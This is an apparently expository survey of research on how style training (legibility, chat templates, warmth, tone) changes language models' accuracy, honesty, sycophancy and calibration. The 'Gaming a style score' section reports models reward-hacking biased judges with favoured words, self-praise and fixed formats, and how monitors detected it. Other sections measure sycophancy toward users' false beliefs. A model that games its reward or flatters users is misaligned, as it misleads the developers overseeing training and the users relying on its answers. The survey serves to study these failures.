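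The verifier had to be much smaller than the prover, and verifiers with roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's training compute worked. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the solutions were poor. When the verifier was the same size as the prover, the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read.

The choice of gate mattered here too. In one version the gate was correctness, and a helpful solution received the verifier's score if it was correct and −2 if it was wrong. The version that worked better used readability as the gate. Any solution less convincing than its batch average received −1, even if it was correct. Above the average, a correct solution received its margin over the average, and a wrong one received the negative of that margin. A correct solution just below average therefore scored −1, while a wrong one half a point above average scored −0.5. Kirchner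 and colleagues suspect that with correctness as the gate, the two roles drifted into different styles, and the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of the errors. The comparison is tentative because they tuned the correctness-gated version less and did not show its solutions to people.

They also warn that they may have overstated how much accuracy is lost by training for legibility. The model had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text, so training it to be readable also constrained how it worked through the problem. They could also have stopped the accuracy-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow. The experiment covers one fairly easy set of problems, and "legible" means only that a hurried contractor could judge whether a solution was right.

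In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose training one model, the solver, only for correctness, then freezing it and training a second model, the translator, to turn its solutions into a checkable form. The readability reward never changes the solver's weights, so it can't make the solver less accurate. The translator can still introduce a mistake or give a neat argument for an answer that the solver reached in some other way. The proposal fits what Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick found when they let models reason before formatting.

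DeepSeek applied a milder version of this idea within one model. R1's helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning.

### Chat templates and variety

A format can also narrow the range of a model's answers. Developers fine-tune chat models on text wrapped in a template, a fixed set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that with these markers, a model's answers to an open-ended request, such as completing a story, were similar in meaning. The effect persisted at high sampling temperatures, which make improbable tokens more likely to be chosen.

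They also fine-tuned the same model with several templates, and the one with the least formatting gave the most varied answers. Using the same template in training and testing mattered for GSM8K and for following instructions, but made little difference to knowledge tests such as MMLU. Variety probably falls because the template's markers appear in every fine-tuning example, so the model associates them with the narrow range of answers in those examples. A product can't drop the template, because the model needs it to separate the user's text from its own. But a developer who wants a varied set of stories or training examples could try generating them with fewer markers.

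### Gaming a style score

Readability, tone and layout often have to be scored by a model, and RL can exploit that model's biases. During R1's training, the score from the helpfulness reward model rose while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used rewards from such models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. In a side experiment, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, and stopped each round once accuracy had fallen below 20%.

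Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately built biases into the reward. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores an answer from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria. A second judge looks for one stylistic feature:

training reward = quality score + 0.5 · feature

An answer that meets half the criteria and has the feature therefore earns as much as a perfect answer without it. The four kinds of feature were particular words ("empower" and related words in one dataset, a closing "feel free" in the other), a kindly tone, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed format such as a three-part layout.

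Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with one feature at a time on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. They counted a run as hacked once the training reward had diverged from the quality score and the feature was common among the highest-scoring answers. Hacking occurred in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, where the feature was rare, though longer training might have led to hacking there too.

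The table gives results on the task the model was trained for and on two general tests. For VerInstruct, the task score comes from IFBench, a separate test of instruction following.

| Training | Hacking began at step | Trained task | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (VerInstruct) | – | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| No added bias | – | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Words | 116 | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
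| Format | 301 | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Before training (HealthBench) | – | 42.8 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| No added bias | – | 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| Tone | 68 | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |
| Words | 91 | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |

Hacking lowered scores by 6.0 to 9.6 points on IFBench and 3.0 to 11.3 points on HealthBench, compared with training without the added bias. In the tone and words runs on HealthBench, the model still ended slightly above its starting score, so the bias cancelled most of the gain from training. In the other four runs, the model ended worse at the task than before training.

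The general scores were a poor guide to this damage. Arena-Hard, a chat test in which another model compares answers, showed no clear drop in four of the six hacked runs. On VerInstruct, the self-praising model had the highest Arena-Hard score and the lowest score on the task. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge also rewards some of the same features. WritingBench scores were lower in all six runs, but in two of them the difference was only 0.1, too small to notice without a control model. Each combination had one main run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

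How early the model began to exploit a feature depended on how that feature related to quality at the start of training. For the first 60 steps, the researchers divided the odds of finding the feature in good answers by the odds of finding it in poor ones. On VerInstruct, this ratio was 1.09 for the favoured words, which the model exploited first, and 0.53 for self-praise, which it exploited last. A feature that accompanies good answers gets reinforced along with them, so it is already common when the model begins to exploit it. The order was the same on HealthBench, though there were only six runs and the size of the bonus also matters. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 on HealthBench made the model start exploiting the favoured words at step 70 instead of step 133.

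Once hacking began, the feature usually spread quickly, rising by at least 40% within 100 steps. The fixed format spread more slowly. Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A style that is hard for the model to produce therefore gives a developer more time to notice the hacking.

Ordinary training has no quality score free of the judge's biases, and a rising reward looks like success. Wang and colleagues therefore tested detectors that had access to the prompts, the answers and sometimes the training reward, but not the quality score. One monitor read three answers from each of 16 points in training and judged each point separately. It missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and showing it the reward didn't help. An agent that compared early answers with late ones, counted suspicious patterns and then searched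 the steps in between found the hacking in all six runs. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. A general coding agent using the same underlying model also detected it in all six, with an average error of 33 steps.

The comparison over time matters because an offer to answer further questions looks harmless in any single reply. A developer can do a cruder version of this check by counting phrases in the highest-scoring answers every hundred steps, and by testing the model on its own task with a program or a different judge. All six runs in the detector test contained hacking, so the test could not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

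## Training for tone, and whether the style or the data causes the loss

Models trained to sound warm have made more factual errors, even though a model can state the same fact kindly or curtly. Researchers disagree about whether the warmth itself or the training text causes these errors. If warmth is the cause, a developer has to use less of it or reward accuracy as well. If the text is the cause, better examples could teach the same tone with little loss of accuracy.

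### Five models trained to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher described the first version of the warmth experiment in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (July 2025), and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. They took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in the voice of a close, supportive friend. They instructed GPT-4o to keep every fact and add little length. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o.

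The tests covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and conspiracy theories. GPT-4o graded the models' free-text answers. Some questions came with a sentence about the user's mood, or with a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. The table shows how many percentage points warm training added to each model's error rate, according to the 2025 version.

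| | Plain question | With a false belief | With sadness | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Average | 6.8 | 8.6 | 11.3 | 14.7 |

Both versions report a rise of 10 to 30 points as their main result. On plain questions, only Mistral-Small reached that range, and GPT-4o stayed below it in every column. Sadness widened the gap between the warm and original versions of Qwen-32B and both Llama models, but narrowed it for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o.

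Ibrahim and colleagues also report that warm models were about 40% more likely than the original models to agree with a user's false belief, and that their error rate was 11 points higher when the user stated one. Part of that gap comes from the general rise in errors, which also occurs when the user states no false belief. On otherwise plain questions, adding a false belief widened the average gap only from 6.8 to 8.6 points.

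Warm answers were shorter, at 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. But adjusting for length only reduced the estimated effect from 7.43 points to 6.99. Refusals also complicate the comparison, because the researchers left them out of the scores on everything except conspiracy theories. Llama-8B refused 708 of 14,000 medical prompts before warm training and 56 after it, so the warm model attempted hundreds of prompts that the original had refused. Even if it got all of these wrong, they would add less than 5 points to its error rate in medicine.

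### What the cold control shows

To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the errors, the researchers also trained Qwen-32B and Llama-70B on the same conversations in a direct, concise, unemotional ("cold") style. The *Nature* version adds GPT-4o. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 points below. On plain questions, Qwen-32B's error rate rose 1.2 points after cold training and Llama-70B's fell 7.1 points.

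Suppose the effects of data and tone simply add up. Let D be the rise in errors from training on these conversations in their original tone, W the further rise from making the answers warm, and C the further rise from making them cold. Then

warm model − original model = D + W

cold model − original model = D + C

warm model − cold model = W − C

The cold control measures the difference between two tones, but it can't separate the effect of warmth from that of the data. D, W and C are the effects of the data, the warm tone and the cold tone, and positive values mean harm. For Llama-70B on plain questions, D + W is 4.8 and D + C is −7.1. These figures fit harmless data, a harmful warm tone and a helpful cold one (D = 0, W = 4.8, C = −7.1). They also fit harmful data, a harmless warm tone and a more helpful cold one (D = 4.8, W = 0, C = −11.9).

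The second explanation is hard to believe for Qwen-32B when a sad user states a false belief. In that case, warm training added 27.5 points to the error rate, and cold training added 0.2. If warmth had no effect, training on the conversations alone would have to add 27.5 points, and the cold style would have to remove 27.3 of them. Warmth, or something that GPT-4o added along with it, almost certainly caused most of the increase.

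GPT-4o may have added more than tone. Its instructions for the warm answers were to reassure users and validate their feelings, and examples full of both could teach a model to agree with the user. The experiment therefore tests warmth as a developer would probably produce it, which involves more than friendly wording.

### The same-data control

Measuring D directly requires training on the original answers. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues did this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026), using 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and three models of about 8 billion parameters each. They trained each model separately on three versions of the data. The first kept the original answers, and the second made them all warm, using instructions from the earlier experiment. The third adapted the tone to the subject: direct for facts, mathematics and code,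 firm for correcting a user's mistakes, professional for medicine and law, and warm for emotional support.

In the table, "knowledge" is the average of TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, and all figures are percentages.

| | Before training | Original tone | Warm | Adapted tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39 | 25 | 41 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | 66.3 | 62.0 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
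| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 83 | 84 | 80 | 91 |
| Qwen3-8B, knowledge | 67.3 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, GSM8K | 82 | 55 | 59 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, knowledge | 63.3 | 54.3 | 58.0 | 55.3 |

Training on the original answers lowered the knowledge scores by 6.3 points on average, and training on the warm ones lowered them by 5.9. In the notation above, D accounts for the whole loss and W is close to zero. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to distribution shift, because ShareGPT consists of long conversations and the tests mostly ask single factual or reasoning questions.

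This is strong evidence that a lower benchmark score after tone training doesn't show that the tone caused the drop. It is weaker evidence about the original claim, because the two teams tested different behaviour. In the reply, TruthfulQA and MedQA were multiple-choice tests, and a warm tone has little room to affect which letter a model picks. This would also explain why most of the warm models in the earlier experiment kept their MMLU scores.

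The reply's test of agreement with users has a similar weakness. Its questions cover philosophy, politics and research opinions, and before any training all three models chose the answer that matched the user's opinion more than 93% of the time, so training could hardly make them more agreeable. The same-data control also included no questions that combined sadness with a false belief, which produced the largest effect in the earlier experiment.

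The reply also used twice the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. It made about 500 updates, if each conversation counts as one example, compared with about 200 for the open models in the earlier experiment. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate greatly reduces the general losses from fine-tuning on a specialised subject. The original-tone data might therefore have done less harm in the earlier experiment than in the reply.

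The cold control is evidence that warm training can do much more harm than cold training on the same conversations. The same-data control is evidence that ShareGPT data can lower benchmark scores without any change of tone. Both can be true, and measuring how much of the original result was due to warmth would require training a model on the original answers and testing it in free text with emotional users and false beliefs. Neither team reports such a test.

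Prompting gives some independent evidence, since it involves no training data. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a warm system prompt, its GSM8K score fell from 91.5% to 84.6% and its TriviaQA score from 73.2% to 62.0%. With a prompt that asked for warmth only on emotional subjects, the scores were 90.4% and 74.6%. TriviaQA required an exact match, so some warm answers may have lost points for their wording. But in the 2025 experiment, a warm prompt raised Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions from 78.1% to 82.5%.

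### A mathematics score that depends on the prompt

In the reply, Llama scored 39% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, 25% after original-tone training and 41% after warm training. The 39% is suspiciously low. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.9% for the same model, and 86.2% after light fine-tuning on ordinary web text. This casts doubt on the apparent finding that the data destroyed much of the model's arithmetic ability and that warmth prevented the loss.

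The likely reason is the prompt. Shi and colleagues asked for an answer in JSON containing only a number, and in their standard system prompt they asked the model to be direct and concise. Zhang and colleagues used worked examples and then extracted the number from the answer. A model that gives the number immediately has no written working to base it on. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick found the same kind of loss when they made models reason and format an answer at the same time.

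Other results in the reply fit this explanation. A warm system prompt alone raised the untrained Llama's score from 39.0% to 64.6%. On a sample of 200 problems, adding a sentence about the user's emotions raised it from 44% to 55%. Either addition could lead the model to write more before it gives the number, though neither teaches it arithmetic. Shi and colleagues also suggest that the detailed warm prompt helped the model organise its reasoning.

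The fall from 39% to 25% could therefore mean that the trained model wrote out less of its working, and the 41% score could mean that the model kept writing it out after warm training. The paper does not report answer lengths for these runs, so this explanation is a guess. The comparison still shows that the two versions of the data had different effects under the same prompt, but it is weak evidence of how well either model can do mathematics.

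The low baseline affects only Llama. Qwen3-8B started at 83% and lost nothing after original-tone training, which counts against a general claim that ShareGPT damages mathematics. DeepSeek-R1 8B fell from 82% to 55%, which Llama's low baseline can't explain. But DeepSeek-R1 8B is a reasoning model trained here on ordinary chat answers, so it may also have stopped reasoning at length.

### Data matched to the tests

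Shi and colleagues then built a smaller set of 4,803 examples, mostly from the training portions of datasets related to their tests. GPT-4o wrote two sets of answers, one all warm and one with the tone adapted to the subject. Training on the warm answers lowered the knowledge scores by 0.6 points on average, compared with 5.9 points for warm training on ShareGPT.

Better data may not be the only reason for the smaller loss. The models also received less than a third as many updates, and the examples gave them practice on the same kinds of question as the tests. They may also have learned less warmth. On CounselBench, where GPT-4o rates the empathy of answers to mental-health questions from 1 to 5, warm training on ShareGPT had raised the average score by 0.60, while warm training on the matched data lowered it by 0.05. The warm models scored better on other empathy measures in the paper,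 so the size of this difference is uncertain, but a weaker style could partly explain the smaller loss.

The matched data also had no original-tone version, so the experiment can compare only the two tones. The comparison is most informative on MASK, the source of the conspiracy questions in the earlier experiment. Shi and colleagues scored honesty by checking whether a model's answer to a neutral question was true, and whether the model contradicted that answer when pressed to write something false.

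| MASK honesty | Before training | ShareGPT, original tone | ShareGPT, warm | ShareGPT, adapted | Matched, warm | Matched, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 34% | 42% | 70% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 63% | 65% | 68% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 68% | 42% | 57% | 72% | 55% | 62% |

Even when the training data matched the tests, uniformly warm training cut Llama's honesty from 50% to 27%, while adapted training cut it to 42%. MASK has only 125 items here, so the 7-point difference between the two matched DeepSeek models could be noise. But models trained on adapted tone scored higher than uniformly warm ones in all six comparisons, by 16 points on average.

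The ShareGPT columns complicate the reply's explanation. Original-tone training doubled Qwen's honesty score but lowered the other two models' scores, and all three models scored higher after warm training than after original-tone training. If distribution shift is the cause, it can raise scores as well as lower them.

The adapted answers may also differ from the warm ones in substance. A firm answer to a mistaken user contains a correction, and GPT-4o wrote the two matched sets under different instructions instead of rewording one set of answers. The result supports adapting tone to the task as a policy, but it doesn't show that the wording alone made the models more honest. The policy also had drawbacks. On matched data, Llama's score on the coding test HumanEval fell from 43% to 32% with adapted tone, but rose to 50% with warm tone.

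*FIGS* (2026) tested newer models for sycophancy over several turns of conversation. A system prompt that asked for proportionate warmth and for holding a position under pressure cut sycophancy from 27.4% to 8.2% in GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 24.9% in Gemini 3.8 Flash, without increasing failures to acknowledge the user's feelings. A prompt with a neutral tone cut sycophancy by a further 5 to 18 points, but 8% to 42% of answers failed to acknowledge those feelings. Warmth and sycophancy are therefore at least partly separable, though sycophancy was still lowest with the neutral tone.

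In RL a model learns from its own answers, so another writer's text can't cause any loss. In one RL run, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B mainly for empathy. Its CounselBench score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 and its GSM8K score stayed at 87%, but its TriviaQA score fell from 35% to 29% and its MASK score from 26% to 20%. Rewarding empathy could have caused these drops, but the MASK drop is seven or eight answers, and the study had no control run with a neutral reward.

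### Learning from another model's answers

ChatGPT wrote the original ShareGPT answers and GPT-4o rewrote them, so the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models were learning from another model's text in both versions of the data, regardless of warmth.

In experiments from 2026, researchers used several pairs of student and teacher models. They trained each student on its teacher's answers to Alpaca, a dataset of general chat requests, and tested it on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Most students kept their scores on MMLU and instruction following. Some did much worse on olympiad problems and MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and the loss was larger on harder problems. Removing the few mathematics questions from Alpaca made no difference.

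Three obvious explanations did not hold up well:

- The student might be copying a weaker teacher. But Qwen models also lost accuracy after training on answers from stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.
- Text that the student finds improbable might disrupt its weights. But perplexity was only weakly related to the loss, and lists of three-digit numbers did much less harm than chat answers despite their higher perplexity.
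- Fine-tuning might damage the model in general. To test this, the researchers labelled some training prompts "mode A" and others "mode B", and used the teacher's answers only in mode B. The student then did worse at mathematics in mode B and kept its ability in mode A.

The remaining explanation is that the student adopts the teacher's way of working through a problem but uses it poorly. A model's reasoning habits include how it divides a problem into steps, when it checks a result and how it lays out equations. Earlier RL trained these habits together with the model's mathematical ability. After training on answers from Llama-8B, Qwen models stopped using the mathematical notation and layout they normally reason in.

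The recovery experiments support this explanation. The researchers trained the damaged student on a small number of general chat answers that it had written before it learned from the teacher. This usually restored most of its mathematical performance, although the answers were unrelated to the tests. Starting a solution with text from the original Qwen also helped the damaged Qwen much more than it helped Llama models, so the opening text did not help simply by revealing the answer.

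In another test, the researchers told models to answer like a pirate, then trained each model on its own pirate answers without that instruction. Scores hardly fell, except on the instruction-following test, which penalises some features of pirate talk. A model can therefore learn a conspicuously different style with almost no loss in performance when it writes its own training examples.

These results suggest a reason for the losses in the same-data control, but they don't fully explain the warmth result. In the first warmth experiment, GPT-4o was trained on answers it had reworded itself, and its error rate on plain questions still rose by 4.1 points. An older ChatGPT had written the original answers, though, so the training text was not entirely GPT-4o's own.

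### A skill that is lost and a skill that is no longer used

A fall in a benchmark score can mean that a model has lost a skill or that it no longer uses it. If a small amount of training that doesn't teach the skill restores the score, the skill was still there. A few dozen chat answers can remind a model to set out its steps, but they can't teach it olympiad mathematics. The recovery can be expressed as

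share recovered = (score after recovery − score after fine-tuning) / (original score − score after fine-tuning)

If a model's score falls from 80% to 50% and brief training brings it back to 74%, the model has recovered 24 of 30 points, or 80% of the loss. The result is more convincing with a control model that never had the skill. If the same training improves the control by as much, the training may be teaching the skill rather than restoring it.

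*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) applied such a test in an experiment comparing a model that had seen worked solutions once with a "drilled" model that had seen the same solutions repeatedly. After further training on bare answers, the drilled model's median response was 103 tokens long, compared with 1,294 for the other. The researchers then trained the drilled model on the base model's own correct solutions to new problems. They had decided in advance to count the reasoning as suppressed rather than lost if five updates closed three quarters of the gap.

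The researchers concluded that the model's ability to reason was suppressed. Making the model open its reasoning section did not bring the reasoning back, but a few training updates on how to reason did. A failed prompt is therefore poor evidence that a skill is gone. LoRA left the original weights intact, so some recovery was always possible. In the student-and-teacher experiments, Qwen models also recovered after training that changed all their weights, but Llama-70B recovered only partly.

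Giving a model more attempts is another way to check whether it still has a skill it isn't using. When the researchers gave a damaged Qwen model up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem, the gap to the original model narrowed but did not close. The damaged model could still solve many of the problems, but did so less often. RL on olympiad problems repaired the damage less reliably than training on the model's own old answers.

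If a fine-tuned model stops reasoning, developers need to know whether it has lost the skill or merely stopped using it, because the remedies differ. An unused skill needs only brief training in the old reasoning style, while a lost one has to be taught again. Until someone repairs the model, the distinction makes no difference to users, who get a model that doesn't reason in either case.

Nobody has reported this test for the warm models. Their stable MMLU scores suggest that much of their knowledge survived, but that the models failed to use it when answering emotional users in free text. A developer could check this by briefly training a warm model on its own earlier answers to unrelated questions. If its accuracy recovered and the warmth remained, the loss would come from how the model had learned to answer, not from the tone. If both accuracy and warmth returned to their original levels,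 the test would not show which of the two caused the loss.

### Teaching the style in the model's own words

The simplest precaution is to let the model write its own training examples, but this can weaken the effect of the training. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compares two sets of rewrites of the same GPT-4.1 answers, which expressed either concern for animal welfare or a wish for self-preservation. GPT-4.1 wrote one set, and the student, Qwen3.5-4B, wrote the other. Training on the student's own rewrites preserved more accuracy on GPQA, but GPT-4.1's rewrites taught both traits more strongly. These traits concern opinion rather than tone, but a developer who wants a warm model may well face the same choice. Comparing the two methods at equal warmth would show whether the student's own text preserves accuracy only because it teaches the trait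 less strongly.

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compared two ways of training a model to give short answers, using either fresh answers from the current model or a fixed set of answers in each of seven rounds. The fresh answers shortened the model's output quickly and kept its accuracy. The fixed sets shortened it modestly and reduced its accuracy a lot, although the loss function was the same. This fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that training on a model's own text changes it less and makes it forget less.

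Sometimes the only available examples are finished answers from people or from a model that hides its reasoning. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), ordinary SFT on such answers cut a reasoning model's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and made its responses much shorter. The paper proposes using a copy of the same model as the teacher, with an example answer in its prompt. The original model, the student, writes its own responses and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for them, so it can learn from the example while keeping its own way of reasoning. A developer could use the same method with warm examples, though the experiment tested tasks, not tone.

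Style training can also weaken a model's safety behaviour. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) found in *When Style Breaks Safety* that adding a small amount of safety data in the same style helps preserve it.

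## What style training does to calibration

Fine-tuning can make a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right, even when its accuracy doesn't change. This matters for style training because tone and hedging are much of the evidence users have for deciding whether to trust an answer. Most measurements compare a base model, which has had only pretraining, with the finished chatbot, so they capture the combined effect of post-training (SFT, preference training and RL) and cannot isolate the effect of style. Experiments on the length and wording of a model's reasoning come closer to testing a style constraint.

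### Confidence in probabilities and confidence in words

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three signs of a model's confidence: the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer, the confidence it states in words when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. These can differ. For example, a model may give the letter B a probability of 60% and then write that it is 95% sure. Most users see only the text, but software that passes doubtful answers to a person may use the probabilities.

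The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so if each token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token answer has a probability of 35% and a thirty-token answer 4%. Training a model to be brief therefore makes it look more confident on this measure, even if it assigns no higher probability to the facts it states. The usual correction is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 90% for both answers.

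Hedges and stated confidence are part of a model's style. A model trained on examples with few hedges, like Han's shortened ones, may sound more confident without any change in the probabilities it assigns to its answers.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

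ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) · | accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome z, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (c − z)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose three models answer ten questions each and get six right:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
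|---|---|---|---|
| 60% every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five answers (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 90% every time | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

For the model whose confidence is always 90%, ECE is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.30, or 30 percentage points, and the Brier score is 0.6 · 0.1² + 0.4 · 0.9² = 0.33. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half.

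A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Because a low ECE is easy to get by accident, it should be reported with a Brier score or an AUROC. AUROC alone isn't enough either, because it stays at 0.50 if the model's confidence rises to 90% on every answer.

Developers rarely publish calibration measurements. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmarks but no calibration results. Most of the evidence comes from smaller models with public weights.

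### How confidence can rise while accuracy stays the same

Take a set of questions with two possible answers each. On every one, the model gives its favourite answer a probability of 60%, and the favourite is right 60% of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose that training rewards the favourite by 1.5β more than the alternative, where β is the weight of a KL anchor penalty. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the odds of the favourite grow by a factor of exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5:

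new odds = (0.6 / 0.4) · 4.5 ≈ 6.7, so new probability ≈ 87%

The model has learned nothing new about the questions, so its most likely answer is still right 60% of the time. Accuracy is unchanged if the model always gives that answer, but the ECE has risen from zero to 27 points.

An ordinary reward for correct answers can create this gap. If the model can't tell the questions apart, its favourite scores 0.6 points on average and the alternative 0.4. The difference of 0.2 equals 1.5β when β is about 0.13. When the model samples answers from its probabilities, accuracy rises from 52% to 57%, because it now picks the favourite more often. A model that commits to its best guess therefore gets more reward than one that keeps its probabilities calibrated.

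Preference training can have a similar effect. If 60% of people prefer one answer to another, a model that matched their preferences would give that answer 60% of the probability it assigns to the two. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out that RLHF and DPO tend to push the preferred answer's share higher than this, which they call preference collapse. They argue that this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is correct.

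Rewarding style alone doesn't change how often a model gives its most common answer, as long as that answer is equally frequent in every style. It does when style and answer are correlated. Suppose a model writes half its answers tersely, and gives its most common answer in 80% of the terse responses and 40% of the long ones, or 60% overall. A reward that multiplies the odds of terseness by 16 makes 94% of responses terse and raises that answer's share to 78%, although the answer is no more likely to be correct. Such a correlation seems likely for a decisive tone, if a model hedges more when it gives an answer to which it assigns a lower probability. A developer can check for it with the same repeated sampling that predicts how much a style will reduce accuracy.

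### Evidence from post-training as a whole

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effect of post-training from that of the chat template. It compares six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU, measuring confidence by the probabilities of the four answer letters. It tests each instruction-tuned model twice, once with the plain prompt that suits a base model and once with the model's chat template.

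| ECE, in points | Base model | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

On average, instruction tuning raised ECE by 13.1 points and accuracy by 3.7, and the template raised ECE by another 2.7 points and accuracy by 1.1. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen improvement at both steps. The models differ widely, and in every family in this table, the larger model of each generation ended up better calibrated than the smaller one.

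The same team also found that format alone affects a model's confidence. They showed each model a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on how they asked, when the answer appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation instead of the user's. The answers were identical, so knowledge can't explain the gap. Moving the answer into the user's turn cut ECE by 10 to 26 points on average without any training, which makes it an easy first remedy.

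Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, report that post-training raised the average confidence of Gemma 3 models on GPQA from around 40% to over 90%. Accuracy on such knowledge tests changed only slightly.

Stated confidence tells a more mixed story. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on three multiple-choice tests. ECE computed from probabilities got worse in all nine comparisons, but ECE computed from stated percentages improved in six. The results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest why:

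| | Accuracy, base → tuned | Stated confidence, base → tuned | ECE of stated confidence, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 82.2% → 82.2% | 49.2% → 90.4% | 33.0 → 8.5 |
| MMLU | 64.1% → 68.4% | 48.2% → 91.8% | 16.6 → 23.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.8% → 75.9% | 46.8% → 91.1% | 24.0 → 15.9 |

The base model's stated confidence averaged just under 50% on every test, and the tuned model's averaged about 91%. On easy questions, 91% happens to be closer to the actual accuracy, so ECE fell, but on MMLU it is further away. Tuning had mostly replaced one stock phrase with another, so the apparent gain in calibration depends on how hard the test is.

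Proskurina and colleagues also tested whether models become less calibrated as their output becomes less varied. They had each model write five explanations for its answer. After tuning, the explanations were more alike in all nine comparisons, but the share of distinct word pairs within them rose in some and fell in others. Neither measure changed consistently with ECE, so a diversity score can't replace a calibration test.

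### Confidence scores after supervised fine-tuning

Post-training combines several methods, and *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) isolates one of them, SFT. The experiment applied SFT to six models on translation, reading comprehension and school mathematics, then tested twelve ways of computing confidence, for 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure. The metric was how well confidence ranked good outputs above bad ones, which is closer to AUROC than to ECE.

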